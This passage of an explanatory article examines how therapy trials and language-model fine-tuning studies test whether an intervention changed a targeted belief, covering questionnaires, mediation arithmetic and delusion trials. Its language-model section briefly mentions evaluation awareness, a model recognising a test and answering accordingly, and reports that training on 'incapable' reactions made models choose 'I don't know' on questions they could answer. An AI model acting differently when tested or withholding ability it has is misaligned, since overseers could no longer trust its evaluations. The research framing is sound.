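# Measuring whether an intervention changed the belief it targeted, in therapy trials and in language models

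## What it takes to show that an intervention changed a belief

Cognitive therapy treats depression and other disorders by working on the patient's beliefs. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed it in the 1960s, and it became known as cognitive behavioural therapy, or CBT, after therapists added behavioural techniques. Its central claim, which can be tested, is that patients get better because certain beliefs change. Developers of language models, the programs that run chatbots, make similar claims when they train a model on text chosen to give it a belief or take one away. In both fields, the usual evidence is the answers the person or model gives afterwards.

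Before treatment, a depressed man reads the statement "If I fail at work, I am a failure as a person" and marks "agree very much". Twelve weeks later he marks "disagree slightly", which lowers his score from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale. His therapist spent several sessions on this idea, so he may have stopped believing it, but at least four other things could have produced the same two marks.

### Five explanations of a lower score

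If the intervention produced *belief change*, the man no longer judges himself by a failure at work. The change should then appear in situations where nobody showed him the sentence, such as when he takes a bad appraisal less hard or volunteers for a task he might botch. Neither observation is decisive alone, since a more cheerful man might do both. Ruling out the alternatives strengthens the case for belief change, but some predictions specific to belief change must also succeed.

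His mood may have improved and changed all his answers. Such a *general shift* would also lower his agreement with gloomy statements that the therapist never addressed, by about as much. To check for this, one can measure comparable beliefs that therapy did not target. One could also repeat the question when his mood drops again, for example after bad news. If his old answer returns, therapy has at least not removed the belief permanently.

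A third possibility is *changed meaning*, which psychologists call a response shift. Therapy teaches people to use words more carefully. In the spring, the man took "fail at work" to include writing any report that his manager criticised, but by the summer he took it to mean losing his job. The 6 and the 3 are then ratings of two different claims, so subtracting one from the other makes little sense. To detect this, an investigator can ask him on both occasions to put the statement into his own words, or ask him afterwards to re-rate his earlier belief using his present understanding of the statement. With many respondents, statistical tests can show whether the item still correlates with related items as it did before.

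He may also still believe what he believed in the spring but say something else because he likes his therapist and knows which answer counts as progress. This *changed reporting* is a demand effect when it comes from his idea of what the investigator wants. Investigators can test for it by keeping the therapy the same and changing the conditions under which he answers. They can use an anonymous form, have a stranger collect it, or hint that the clinic expects no improvement. If his answer changes with the audience, it depends at least partly on the audience.

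The last possibility is *rehearsed responses*. The man has practised a sensible reply to this sentence so often that he now gives it promptly and sincerely. He is not trying to please anyone, so anonymity does not change his answer. But when a contract falls through, he reacts as he did before. Researchers can distinguish this from belief change by testing him on material he has not practised, such as a new situation that should evoke the same belief without familiar wording to prompt the reply. *The Dysfunctional Attitude Scale* (Weissman, 1979) describes an example in its review of older questionnaires. The developer of a scale of rational thinking conceded that he did not know what a high score meant. It might only show that his subjects knew the book on rational living they had been required to read.

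These explanations can all be partly true of one patient. A three-point drop might come about equally from changes in mood and belief, and slightly from politeness, so the practical question is usually how much each contributed.

### Beck's model and what therapy does to a belief

The expectation that a changed belief will show outside the questionnaire comes from Beck's account of how beliefs work, which the medical reference StatPearls (2026) sets out in levels. Automatic thoughts, a person's immediate interpretations of events, are nearest the surface. If a friend passes in the hallway without a greeting, someone who thinks "he hates me" feels upset and avoids the friend next time, while someone who thinks "he is in a hurry" does neither. Intermediate beliefs are the next level down, and are rules and assumptions such as "To be accepted, I should always please others." Core beliefs are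 at the bottom, and are global, rigid ideas about the self and the world, such as "I am unlovable" or "I am inadequate".

The statement about failing at work is an intermediate belief, a rule that links an event to a judgment about oneself. In Beck's account, one core belief can produce many such rules, and each rule can produce many automatic thoughts. A therapist who changes a core belief or a rule should therefore also see changes in the rules or automatic thoughts it produces, including ones that nobody worked on.

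The therapist helps the patient notice automatic thoughts and examine them through what the Beck Institute (2021) describes as gentle Socratic questioning. When a thought amounts to a prediction, they design a behavioural experiment to test it. Our patient might predict that his colleagues will despise him if he admits a mistake in a meeting, so he admits one and watches how they react. When a thought turns out to be valid, according to the Beck Institute, the therapist turns to solving the problem or helping the patient accept it. The aim is accuracy, so a patient who leaves treatment rejecting every unwelcome statement has not fully met it.

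It is less clear what happens to the belief. The patient may revise it. It may instead become dormant until some event reactivates it, as Weissman, following Beck, says depressive beliefs can. Or the belief may stay the same while the patient gets better at answering it. Barber and DeRubeis (2001) tested for that last possibility in *Change in Compensatory Skills in Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, using a measure of such skills called the Ways of Responding. Their 27 depressed patients' scores changed over 12 weeks of cognitive therapy. The sample is small, and the result leaves open whether the beliefs changed too. But a patient who still has the old thought and has learned to argue with it could honestly choose an answer on either side of "neutral".

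### The main questionnaires

Weissman wrote the Dysfunctional Attitude Scale (DAS) because she thought existing scales measured general feelings rather than the underlying rules. She collected typical statements of depressed patients from clinicians and drafted items with the absolute words these patients use, such as "always", "must" and "nothing". Psychiatry residents and graduate students tried out a first draft of 85 items. Beck reviewed the next draft, and after further changes the scale had 100 items. She gave these to 275 undergraduates and used their answers to build two parallel forms.

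Form A, with 40 items, became the standard version. Respondents rate each statement on a seven-point scale from "totally agree" to "totally disagree". The most adaptive answer scores 1 and the most maladaptive 7, so totals run from 40 to 280. One item reads "I am nothing if a person I love doesn't love me". The scale is reliable by the usual measures. *A Cross-Cultural Study of the Cognitive Model of Depression* cites internal consistencies of .84 to .92 (1 would mean the items vary perfectly together) and a correlation of .80 between totals taken eight weeks apart.

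That reliability applies to the total score. Weissman treated the scale as measuring one general tendency, and she wrote that she was not much concerned with whether answers to single items were stable. This was sensible for her purpose, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to track one target belief. A trial that reports only a DAS total cannot show which belief changed, and a single item is a weak measure on its own.

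In *Distinguishing the Dimensions of the Original Dysfunctional Attitude Scale*, Brown, Delgadillo and Golino (2023) analysed answers that 2,041 psychiatric outpatients had given to all 100 items. Studies of the short forms usually find two dimensions, one about achievement and one about approval. Brown and colleagues found three more: imperatives ("should", "must"), cognitive flexibility and negative expectancy. They also note that the if–then wording of many items can make answers ambiguous. Their clearest example comes from an anxiety questionnaire, where answering "not at all" to "It scares me when I feel faint" can mean that faintness is not frightening or that the person never feels faint. Our patient's statement is ambiguous in the same way for someone who has never failed at work.

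Automatic-thought questionnaires measure the surface level of Beck's model by asking respondents how often a thought occurs. *Cognitive behavioral treatment for depressed adolescents*, a trial of a group course, used a 17-item DAS and an eight-item automatic-thought questionnaire, with ratings from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("all the time") for thoughts such as "I'm so disappointed in myself". Using both makes sense because how often a person has a thought can differ from how strongly they believe it. Someone may still have a thought every day after they have stopped taking it seriously.

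Therapists also use conviction ratings, which need no printed scale. The patient rates how strongly he believes a stated thought right now, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). This rating comes closest of all these measures to the target belief, because therapist and patient can word the thought to fit. It is also the most vulnerable to changed reporting and to rehearsal, because the patient knows exactly which belief is being treated and often gives the number to the therapist.

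### Construct validity, and checks as against outcomes

Construct validity is the degree to which a score tracks the attribute the researcher claims it measures. Researchers test it by working out what should be true of the scores if the claim is right and checking whether it is, since no single figure can establish construct validity. Weissman made three such predictions: DAS scores should rise with depressed mood, they should be more stable over time than mood, and in people who are well, high scores should come before symptoms. The first is a weak test because a questionnaire that measured only mood would easily pass it, but such a questionnaire could fail the other two.

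The evidence since then is mixed. Brown and colleagues cite much work that supports the DAS as a measure of vulnerability to depression, but also studies in which scores simply rose and fell with symptoms. They also note that some patients repeatedly choose the most extreme "adaptive" answer, whether or not the item warrants it. This habit predicts relapse, so an excellent score can be a sign of higher risk.

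A measure can also be validated for a broad claim but not for the narrower one that matters. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, wrote an inventory of 96 everyday situations with six possible replies to each. Each reply expresses the belief that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive counterpart of one of these beliefs. Nine clinically trained raters who did not have the key matched replies to beliefs correctly 79.5% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. They then gave a 48-item Chinese version to 515 adults. The number of negative replies a person chose correlated at −0.56 with self-esteem and at 0.51 with depressive symptoms. People above the usual cut-off for depression chose a negative reply on 36.4% of items, against 18.8% for the rest.

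So the inventory measures negative belief about the self, but it is less able to separate one negative belief from another. Wu and colleagues checked whether people who chose "worthless" replies, for example, at one level of Beck's model chose them again at other levels more than they chose "unlovable" or "incapable" ones. They hardly did, as the two correlations differed by only 0.01. Using this inventory to show that therapy changed a patient's belief that he is incapable, but not his belief that he is unlovable, would therefore rely on the weakest part of its validity in people.

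Manipulation checks are also confused with outcomes. A manipulation check shows whether the intervention changed its immediate target as intended, while an outcome is the result its designers ultimately wanted. For our patient, the statement about failure is a check, and the outcome is that he sleeps and goes back to work. He may give up the belief and stay depressed, or a drug may relieve his depression though no one ever discussed his beliefs. A trial whose only measure of success is the belief questionnaire therefore has a check but no outcome. To claim mediation, that the therapy changed the belief and the changed belief then relieved the depression, an investigator needs both measurements and some evidence of which changed first.

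### Specificity as a contrast

One of the rivals, the general shift, yields to simple arithmetic. Specificity is the degree to which the target belief moved more than comparable beliefs that nobody targeted. To measure it, take the change in the target minus the change in the matched non-target beliefs, do this in the treated group and again in a control group, and subtract the second result from the first:

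specificity = (ΔT − ΔN) in the treated group − (ΔT − ΔN) in the control group

Here ΔT is the average change in the target belief and ΔN is the average change in the non-target beliefs. In this example with invented numbers, patients rate their conviction in each belief from 0 to 100 before and after twelve weeks of either therapy or waiting for therapy.

| Group | Belief | Before | After | Change |
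|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Target | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Therapy | Non-target | 78 | 63 | −15 |
| Waiting list | Target | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Waiting list | Non-target | 78 | 70 | −8 |

The target belief fell by 15 points more than the other beliefs in the therapy group and by 2 points more in the waiting-list group, so the contrast is −15 − (−2) = −13. The estimated effect of therapy would have been 30 points from a before-and-after comparison, and 20 points from a comparison of the two groups on the target belief alone.

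This contrast illustrates the logic and is not a standard index with agreed thresholds. It depends heavily on choosing non-target beliefs that start about as strong as the target, respond to mood about as much, and have as much room to fall. On Beck's theory, real change in one belief should spread to others that share its source, so the subtraction would remove part of the effect the investigator is looking for. The contrast also does not rule out changed reporting or rehearsal. A patient who wants to please knows which belief he is supposed to have given up, and the replies he has practised concern that belief too, so either the wish to please or the rehearsal could produce the −13 without a change in belief.

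### Language models and the functional sense of "belief"

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a given text. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. In *Talking About Large Language Models (2022)*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan describes its basic function as generating statistically likely continuations of word sequences, and stresses how versatile that function is. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

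Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Each step adjusts the parameters to make the chosen text slightly more probable. Developers often freeze the original parameters and train only a small add-on called an adapter. Wu and colleagues trained six adapters for each of ten models, one per core belief. They trained each adapter on about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from the standpoint of that belief.

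This procedure makes certain sentences more likely without referring to beliefs, so rehearsed responses are the default explanation for any change in what the model says. When researchers speak of a model's belief, they mostly mean something functional. Wu and colleagues count a model as having a belief when its responses form the pattern that Beck's theory predicts for that belief, and they leave open whether the model experiences anything.

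Whether models have such patterns is partly an empirical matter. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different requests to a range of models about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain a case was a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. Some requests called for a probability, some for a decision about testing, and some for accepting or refusing a bet at given odds. From part of a model's answers Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, and used that number to predict the remaining answers. For a yes-or-no decision the prediction took the form

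logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and each request has its own fitted *a* and *b*. The simple form is important, because with no limit on how *z* may translate into answers, one number could encode any behaviour whatever. For highly capable models the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse, and a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. This is good evidence that a strong model's answers about one case hang together as if a single degree of belief lay behind them. The test covers yes-or-no facts about patients, games and experiments, though, and it does not reach beliefs about the self.

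In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling a language model's internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and use, meaning that the model draws on the representation when it produces an answer. They argue for applying the criteria together because any one alone can mislead.

Philosophers disagree about whether any state of a language model should be called a belief. On the interpretationist view, which Smolin and Wilder describe without endorsing, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Are language models rational?* (2024) starts from the premise that an internal state can represent the world without being a belief, because truth is the standard for belief and a false belief is defective.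 Shanahan doubted in 2022 that a model could take a full part in human talk of truth, since it does not inhabit the world that speakers share. His *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) presents this as a doubt about words, holding that it is not always appropriate to apply "belief" to a model's output where one would apply it to a person's. Researchers run the experiments without settling this question.

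The rival explanations also apply to a trained model, with some adjustment. The counterpart of a lifted mood is a change in tone, since training on gloomy sentences may make every gloomy answer more likely. A question may work differently when the model is in another role. A model may also recognise a test and answer accordingly, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Wu and colleagues designed their study to distinguish three possibilities. If training had only tied the model to certain wordings, its answers to other kinds of question should change in no particular direction. If the model had picked up a negative tone, all the negative beliefs should rise together. If it had acquired the belief, that belief should rise and the others should not. The results depended on the instrument. On established self-report scales, given as ratings, the trained models moved towards the positive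 or negative end without separating worth, connection and competence. On the forced-choice inventory, the trained belief rose more than the others of its kind, except that models trained on "unlovable" shifted more towards "worthless".

The inventory is a manipulation check. To measure an outcome, Wu and colleagues gave the models factual multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an added option. On questions that both versions got right without that option, models trained on "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on "capable" ones. The phrase occurs in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" training replies, so repetition of a trained phrase explains little of the difference. A general shift in tone is harder to rule out for one of the models, Gemma-4-E4B. Its "incapable" training raised abstention by 11.9 points over the positive counterpart,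 and training on the two other negative beliefs raised it by 7.4 and 6.2 points.

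## Therapy trials that measure beliefs and symptoms together

A shift that moves every gloomy answer at once is a problem in therapy trials too. If belief and symptom scores both fall, comparing scores before and after treatment does not show which change produced the other, or whether something else produced both. So researchers measure beliefs and symptoms in the same patients and analyse them together, usually by mediation analysis. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can look like much stronger evidence of causation than it is.

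### The arithmetic of mediation

Suppose investigators randomly assign depressed patients to cognitive therapy or a waiting list. After twelve weeks, every patient fills in the 40-item DAS and a depression questionnaire. This example uses invented numbers.

On average, the therapy group scores 10 points lower on depression than the waiting-list group. This is the total effect of therapy, *c*. The therapy group also scores 20 points lower on the DAS, and this effect of treatment on belief is path *a*. Path *b* runs from belief to symptom. To estimate it, the investigators compare patients who had the same treatment, and find that a patient who scores one point lower on the DAS tends to score 0.4 points lower on depression. Multiplying the two paths gives the indirect effect:

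*a* × *b* = −20 × 0.4 = −8

Of the 10 points by which therapy lowered depression, 8 appear to have come about through changed beliefs. The remaining 2 are the direct effect, *c′*. The same thing in equations, with treatment equal to 1 for therapy and 0 for the waiting list, is

belief = constant + *a* · treatment + error

depression = constant + *c′* · treatment + *b* · belief + error

*c* = *c′* + *a* · *b*

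The investigators would report that beliefs mediated 80% of the effect. To check that *a* × *b* is not just due to chance, they would typically draw about a thousand new samples from their own data, recalculate it for each, and see whether the middle 95% of the results excludes zero.

Therapy was randomly assigned, so *a* and *c* estimate its effects. Path *b* is an ordinary correlation between two questionnaires, because patients' final DAS scores were not randomly assigned. The estimate of the indirect effect is therefore reliable only to the extent that this correlation is causal.

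### The same numbers when beliefs cause nothing

Now suppose that beliefs have no effect on depression. Each patient has an overall severity of illness, and therapy lowers it by one unit. Each unit of severity adds 20 points to the DAS and 10 points to the depression score. Therapy then lowers the DAS by 20 points and the depression score by 10, so *a* and *c* are the same as before.

Within each group, let severity vary with a standard deviation of 1, and let the DAS contain random error with a standard deviation of 10. The slope from DAS to depression is their covariance divided by the variance of the DAS:

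*b* = (20 × 10 × 1²) / (20² × 1² + 10²) = 200 / 500 = 0.4

This also gives the same *b*. The indirect effect is again −8 and the investigators again report 80% mediation, even though changing patients' beliefs would not reduce their depression. If the DAS had no random error, *b* would be 0.5 and the mediated share would be 100%. A high share may therefore mean only that the belief questionnaire reliably measures how depressed people are.

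Symptoms could also affect beliefs. A man who is sleeping again and getting through his workday has less reason to agree that he is a failure, and this effect would produce similar correlations.

Some trial designs give better evidence about whether a change in belief relieved the symptoms. If investigators measure both every week or two, they can see whether a patient's belief score drops before his symptoms ease. This order is not proof, because a general improvement might affect DAS scores a fortnight before it affects sleep and appetite. But if the belief changes only after the symptoms ease, it cannot have relieved them. Investigators can also include a comparison treatment that never discusses beliefs, to see whether belief scores fall anyway. The best option is to manipulate the mediator by giving both groups the same treatment except for one ingredient that should change the belief.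 The evidence is then more than a correlation, although the ingredient may have other effects, such as giving patients more hope.

### CBT against other treatments

*The effects of cognitive behavior therapy for adult depression on dysfunctional thinking* (2015) is a meta-analysis of 26 randomised trials with 2,002 patients. CBT reduced dysfunctional thinking by half a standard deviation more than control conditions did (*g* = 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.62), and the difference was almost as large at follow-up (*g* = 0.46). Effects on dysfunctional thinking were strongly associated with effects on depression. Beck's model predicts these results, but they would also occur in the invented example, where beliefs cause nothing.

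The comparisons with other treatments are more informative. CBT's advantage over other psychotherapies on dysfunctional thinking was only 0.17, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31), and its advantage over medication was 0.04. Only four trials compared CBT with medication, and trial quality was generally less than optimal, so these results don't establish that the true differences are zero.

The one exception was the DAS, on which CBT did better than other psychotherapies by 0.29. CBT may have a small specific effect on the rules that cognitive therapists work on. But it also gives patients a lot of practice at spotting "must" and "always" in sentences much like those on the DAS, and that practice could plausibly produce an advantage of this size.

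In the meta-analysis, the similar belief scores after different treatments fit two readings. On the *shared-mechanism* reading, changed beliefs relieve depression however they come about, and a drug or a sympathetic listener can change them as well as Socratic questioning can. On the *symptom* reading, negative beliefs are part of depression, like poor sleep, and fade when the depression does. The scores do count against the narrower claim that CBT works by changing beliefs and that other treatments leave beliefs unchanged. The evidence on depressed children and adolescents is similarly ambiguous. Negative thinking statistically mediates the effect of CBT, but this mediation may not be specific to CBT.

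*Processes of change in digital interventions for depression* (Domhardt, Mennel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 randomised trials of digital treatments, with 8,110 participants. The trials tested 31 cognitive mediators, 29 behavioural ones and 24 others, and the review analysed them by category. The combined indirect effect was −0.068 (−0.093 to −0.047) for cognitive mediators, across 14 studies, and −0.037 for behavioural mediators, across 13. Two cognitive mediators were also analysed separately, and neither had a significant indirect effect: interpretation bias, which is a tendency to read ambiguous events negatively, and dysfunctional attitudes.

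A non-significant result in a subset of trials may only mean that there were too few of them. Still, the result is awkward for Beck's model, because mediation appeared for a mixed category of cognitive measures rather than for dysfunctional attitudes, the beliefs central to the model.

### Which changes first, the belief or the depression

*Exploring mechanisms of change in cognitive therapy and interpersonal psychotherapy* (Lemmens, Galindo-Garre and colleagues, 2017) reports on a Dutch trial of 151 depressed outpatients. Seventy-six had cognitive therapy and 75 had interpersonal psychotherapy, which works on relationships and social events and does not systematically challenge beliefs. On three occasions, patients completed a 17-item Dysfunctional Attitude Scale (DAS), scored from 17 to 119, and the Beck Depression Inventory, scored from 0 to 63.

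| Measure and treatment | Start | 3 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, cognitive therapy | 61.1 | 60.0 | 51.4 |
| DAS, interpersonal psychotherapy | 62.9 | 60.7 | 54.9 |
| Depression, cognitive therapy | 28.4 | 22.4 | 13.7 |
| Depression, interpersonal psychotherapy | 31.2 | 24.1 | 16.0 |

After three months, depression scores in the cognitive therapy group had fallen by 6.0 of an eventual 14.7 points, while scores on the Dysfunctional Attitude Scale had fallen by 1.1 of an eventual 9.7. On average, then, symptoms seem if anything to have improved first. But the order can differ between individual patients, so Lemmens and colleagues also correlated the changes. Between three and seven months, patients whose attitudes improved more also improved more in depression (r = 0.42). Early change in either measure hardly predicted later change in the other (r = 0.12 from attitudes to depression,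 0.11 from depression to attitudes).

They then fitted statistical models that estimate change without measurement error and found no significant indirect effect through dysfunctional attitudes. Self-esteem was the only one of their five candidate mediators whose early change significantly predicted later change in depression. Self-esteem improved about equally in both treatments, so it did not explain any difference between them.

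Lemmens and colleagues think the timing of their questionnaires is the most likely reason they found so little. Patients sometimes improve a great deal between one session and the next, and assessments three or four months apart would miss the order in which beliefs and symptoms changed. They also point out that the depression inventory contains items about negative thoughts and self-esteem. Some of the correlation of 0.42 may therefore come from similar questions appearing in both questionnaires.

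Comparing two active treatments raises a further difficulty, because the indirect effect concerns only the difference between them. If both change beliefs equally, path *a* is close to zero, and so is *a* × *b*, no matter how much beliefs matter to recovery. A null result is therefore evidence against the idea that cognitive therapy works through a mechanism of its own, but little evidence against the idea that both treatments work by changing beliefs.

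An earlier comparison of the same two therapies gave the theory more support. According to Lemmens and colleagues, Quilty, McBride and Bagby found in 2008 that cognitive therapy changed dysfunctional attitudes more than interpersonal psychotherapy did, and that this change mediated its effect on depression. But they took measurements only before and after treatment, so they could not tell whether the attitudes or the symptoms changed first. Improvement in the symptoms could also have changed the attitudes.

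Medication makes a sharper contrast because it involves no discussion of the patient's beliefs. In *Cognitive change in cognitive behavioural therapy versus pharmacotherapy for adult depression*, Dozois analysed a trial comparing 16 weeks of CBT (54 patients) with antidepressants (50 patients). Patients reported their symptoms, dysfunctional attitudes, cognitive distortions and negative automatic thoughts at the start and at weeks 4, 8 and 16. These repeated measurements allow a test of cross-lagged effects, which is whether the belief score at one visit predicts symptoms at the next after accounting for the symptoms the patient already had, and whether symptoms predict later beliefs in the same way.

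Both treatments reduced symptoms and negative thinking, which were moderately correlated at any one visit. But neither the cross-lagged effects nor the indirect effects of treatment through belief were significant. This could be because both questionnaires measured the same underlying severity, or because a changed belief relieves depression within days, in which case measurements four weeks or more apart would record both changes together. A sample of 104 patients is also small for detecting a modest lagged effect. The result therefore fails to support the cognitive model without showing that it is false.

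### Leaving out the work on beliefs

A component trial removes the part of therapy meant to change the belief, rather than measuring whether the belief changes before the symptoms do. In the best-known one, Neil Jacobson and colleagues (1996) compared full cognitive therapy for depression with two reduced versions. The smaller version was behavioural activation alone, in which the therapist helps the patient return to rewarding activities. The full treatment relieved depression no better than the reduced versions, and the reduced versions changed negative thinking just as much.

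Patients' negative thinking changed along with their symptoms, so the trial shows only that explicit work on beliefs was unnecessary for either change. If patients had recovered while their thinking stayed the same, it would have shown that recovery does not need belief change. On the shared-mechanism reading, a man who goes back to his football club and finds people pleased to see him has received evidence against "nobody likes me", and a therapist need not spell it out. Beck's own behavioural experiments rely on this. On the symptom reading, activity lifted the man's mood, and his better mood changed his answers on the belief measure.

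Component trials test a technique well but provide only weak evidence about the theory behind it. Stronger evidence against the theory would be a trial in which one version of therapy lowered belief scores more than another but did not reduce depression more, provided the trial was large enough to detect a difference.

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) is based on the theory that patients do not need to change a thought, because gaining distance from it already weakens its influence on behaviour. *One year follow-up and mediation in cognitive behavioral therapy* concerns a trial comparing ACT with CBT for depression. The researchers expected CBT to do better, but found no difference straight after treatment or six months later. They planned to test two mediators, dysfunctional attitudes and decentering, which is the ability to see a thought as a passing event in the mind. The results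 show that a therapy can work about as well without aiming to change beliefs. The ACT patients' beliefs may have changed anyway, since someone who stops engaging with a thought may also stop believing it.

### Conviction in a persecutory delusion

One problem with depression trials is that a DAS total does not isolate any one belief. A persecutory delusion, an unfounded belief that others intend harm, is a much narrower target. Each patient can state the delusion in their own words, such as "Someone intends to kill me", and rate their conviction from 0 to 100%.

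*Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)* (Freeman, Emsley and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 130 patients who had held such a belief for at least three months with at least 60% conviction. Almost all had a prescription for antipsychotic medication. The researchers randomly assigned 64 patients to the Feeling Safe Programme and 66 to befriending, and offered each patient about 20 individual sessions over six months.

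Patients in the programme chose modules on things that may keep a delusion going, such as worry, poor sleep and low self-confidence. Most (88%) also completed a module in which they entered situations they feared without their usual precautions. In befriending, the therapist acted as a good friend would, talking mainly about everyday topics and not confronting the patient. The same nine psychologists gave both treatments, and patients rated the two about equally credible. These similarities remove much of the difference in attention and hope that weakens a comparison with a waiting list.

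By six months, conviction had fallen from 87% to 49% in the programme and from 86% to 60% with befriending. After adjustment for starting scores and therapist, the difference was 10.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 19.8). At twelve months it was 8.4 points, and the interval included zero. Freeman and colleagues report the six-month effect as a Cohen's *d* of 0.86. They divided the difference by the standard deviation at the start of the trial, which was only about 12 because participants needed high conviction to enter. By six months the standard deviations had grown to 27 and 36, and dividing by those gives an effect size of about 0.34.

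The programme improved wellbeing, anger and sleep more than befriending did, but it had no clear advantage on depression, hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. The difference in depression on the Beck inventory was 2.3 points in its favour, with an interval from 5.5 points in its favour to 0.9 against. A general lift in mood therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in conviction. This is better evidence of a specific change in belief than the depression trials provide. The treatment may still have changed what patients reported rather than what they believed. The assessors did not know which treatment a patient had received, but the patients knew and supplied the ratings themselves.

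Conviction fell by 27 points in the befriending group, even though its therapists did not dispute the delusions. Some of that drop would probably have happened without treatment, especially since the trial admitted people only when their conviction was high. The trial had no untreated group, so it is impossible to say how much.

Freeman and colleagues also tested twelve possible mediators of the difference, one at a time. Agreement with "I feel vulnerable" accounted for 97.7% of the programme's effect on conviction, and patients' rating of the possibility that they were mistaken accounted for 94.1%. Positive beliefs about other people accounted for 41.1%, worry for 27.1%, and a tendency to jump to conclusions for 0.6%. The twelve shares add up to about 408%, so they are not separate portions of one effect.

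The figure of 94.1% is the easiest to explain, because the supposed mediator, people's estimate of the chance that they are mistaken, is very nearly the reverse of the outcome, their conviction. Someone who is 87% sure that people mean him harm should put the chance of being mistaken at about 13%, and the averages roughly fit this pattern. In the programme group, average conviction fell from 87% at the start to 49% after treatment, while the average estimate of the chance of being mistaken rose from 19% to 48%. The mediator and the outcome were also measured at the same six-month assessment, so nobody can tell which changed first.

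The programme lowered the vulnerability rating by 12.7 points more than befriending did, but it raised agreement with the seemingly opposite belief, "I generally feel safe around other people", by only 6.5 points more, which could be chance. Freeman and colleagues think the therapy weakened the influence of threatening memories without doing enough to build up a belief in safety. If they are right, a single score combining both ratings would have hidden this.

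The average difference also hides a lot of variation between patients. *Learning How to Improve the Treatment of Persecutory Delusions*, a later analysis of the trial, divides 114 of the patients into four classes. In the largest, with 44 patients, the two treatments had almost the same effect on conviction. The programme did much better in two classes with 41 patients between them. In one of these, conviction at six months was 21% after the programme and 52% after befriending. The remaining 29 patients, who had started out almost certain of their delusion, did better with befriending, with conviction at 63% after a year against 83% for the programme. Classes this small could differ by that much through chance, but the pattern suggests that the mean difference of 10.7 points may not describe how therapy changed each patient's belief.

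### Experiments on safety behaviours

The closest examples of researchers manipulating a mediator directly are experiments on safety behaviours, the precautions people take against an imagined danger. A man who thinks that passengers on a bus will attack him gets off early, and a woman with panic disorder who believes that her racing heart is the start of a heart attack sits down at once. Each concludes that the precaution prevented the harm, so neither finds out that the belief was wrong.

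An experimenter can put everyone in the same feared situation and vary only whether they take their usual precautions. This design suits panic disorder, because patients expect a catastrophe within minutes. *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions* (Freeman, Bradley and colleagues, 2016) cites several small experiments on anxiety disorders in which threat beliefs weakened more in people who tested their fears without precautions than in people who had exposure alone. The experiment on panic disorder (Salkovskis and colleagues, 1999) had nine patients in each condition.

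Freeman and colleagues used the same design with 30 patients who had persecutory delusions. Each spent about half an hour in a virtual underground train and a virtual lift, among growing numbers of computer-generated passengers. The experimenters encouraged half of the patients to use any precautions that gave them confidence, such as avoiding eye contact. They asked the other half to drop these precautions and do nearly the opposite, such as standing very close to a passenger and staring. By the end of the day, conviction had fallen by 33 points among the patients who dropped their precautions and by 11 among those who kept them, an adjusted difference of 22 points (3 to 41). The patients who dropped their precautions also reported less distress when they repeated a real outing, such as a walk to the local shop.

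The patients seem to have followed the instructions. In the last train scene, those told to drop their precautions walked about 10.5 metres further than the others. Both groups faced the same virtual passengers, so time in virtual reality cannot explain the difference in conviction, but what the patients heard beforehand might. The instructions for dropping precautions included the sentence "This will make you much more confident that nothing bad is going to happen." The exposure group heard a less direct promise, that they would have a chance to learn they were safer than they feared. Neither patients nor researchers were blind to the condition, and a patient who wanted to please the researchers would have known which way to move the rating. However, when the last 11 patients rated how much they expected their assigned condition to help, the exposure group's average was slightly higher.

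In *Automated virtual reality cognitive therapy versus virtual reality mental relaxation therapy*, Freeman, Lister and colleagues (2023) compared relaxation with THRIVE, a cognitive treatment of four half-hour sessions. Thirty-nine patients practised dropping their defences in a virtual shopping centre, while another 41 did relaxation exercises on virtual beaches or in forests with no other people present. Conviction fell by about as much in both groups. After four weeks, the adjusted difference was 2.2 points in favour of the cognitive treatment (95% confidence interval from 12.8 points in its favour to 8.4 against).

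In the mediation analysis, defence behaviours were strongly related to conviction (path *b*). Each extra point on the scale of defence behaviours went with 0.73 more points of conviction. But relaxation reduced defence behaviours about as much as the cognitive treatment did, so the difference between treatments (path *a*) was close to zero. The indirect effect was therefore only −0.52 and not clearly different from zero. Dividing it by the total effect of −0.07 gives a "proportion mediated" of 751%, a statistic that is useless when two treatments hardly differ. Belief in safety also rose by 18 points across the two groups together, with no clear difference between them.

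An earlier Dutch trial with 116 patients, cited by Freeman and colleagues, found stronger evidence of mediation. Sixteen sessions of CBT in virtual reality reduced persecutory ideas more than a waiting list did, and a drop in defence behaviours mediated the effect. But comparing treatment with a waiting list makes path *a*, the treatment's effect on the mediator, easy to find, since almost anything that helps patients will reduce defence behaviours more than waiting does.

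The results of the three trials of delusional conviction depend heavily on which comparison is made. The figures are unadjusted average ratings, in per cent.

| Trial | Treatment | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling Safe, six months | Cognitive therapy | 87.1 | 49.4 | 37.7 |
| Feeling Safe, six months | Befriending | 86.4 | 59.6 | 26.8 |
| Virtual reality, one day | Dropping precautions | 79.8 | 46.5 | 33.3 |
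| Virtual reality, one day | Keeping precautions | 78.5 | 67.6 | 10.9 |
| THRIVE, four weeks | Cognitive treatment | 78.1 | 52.1 | 26.0 |
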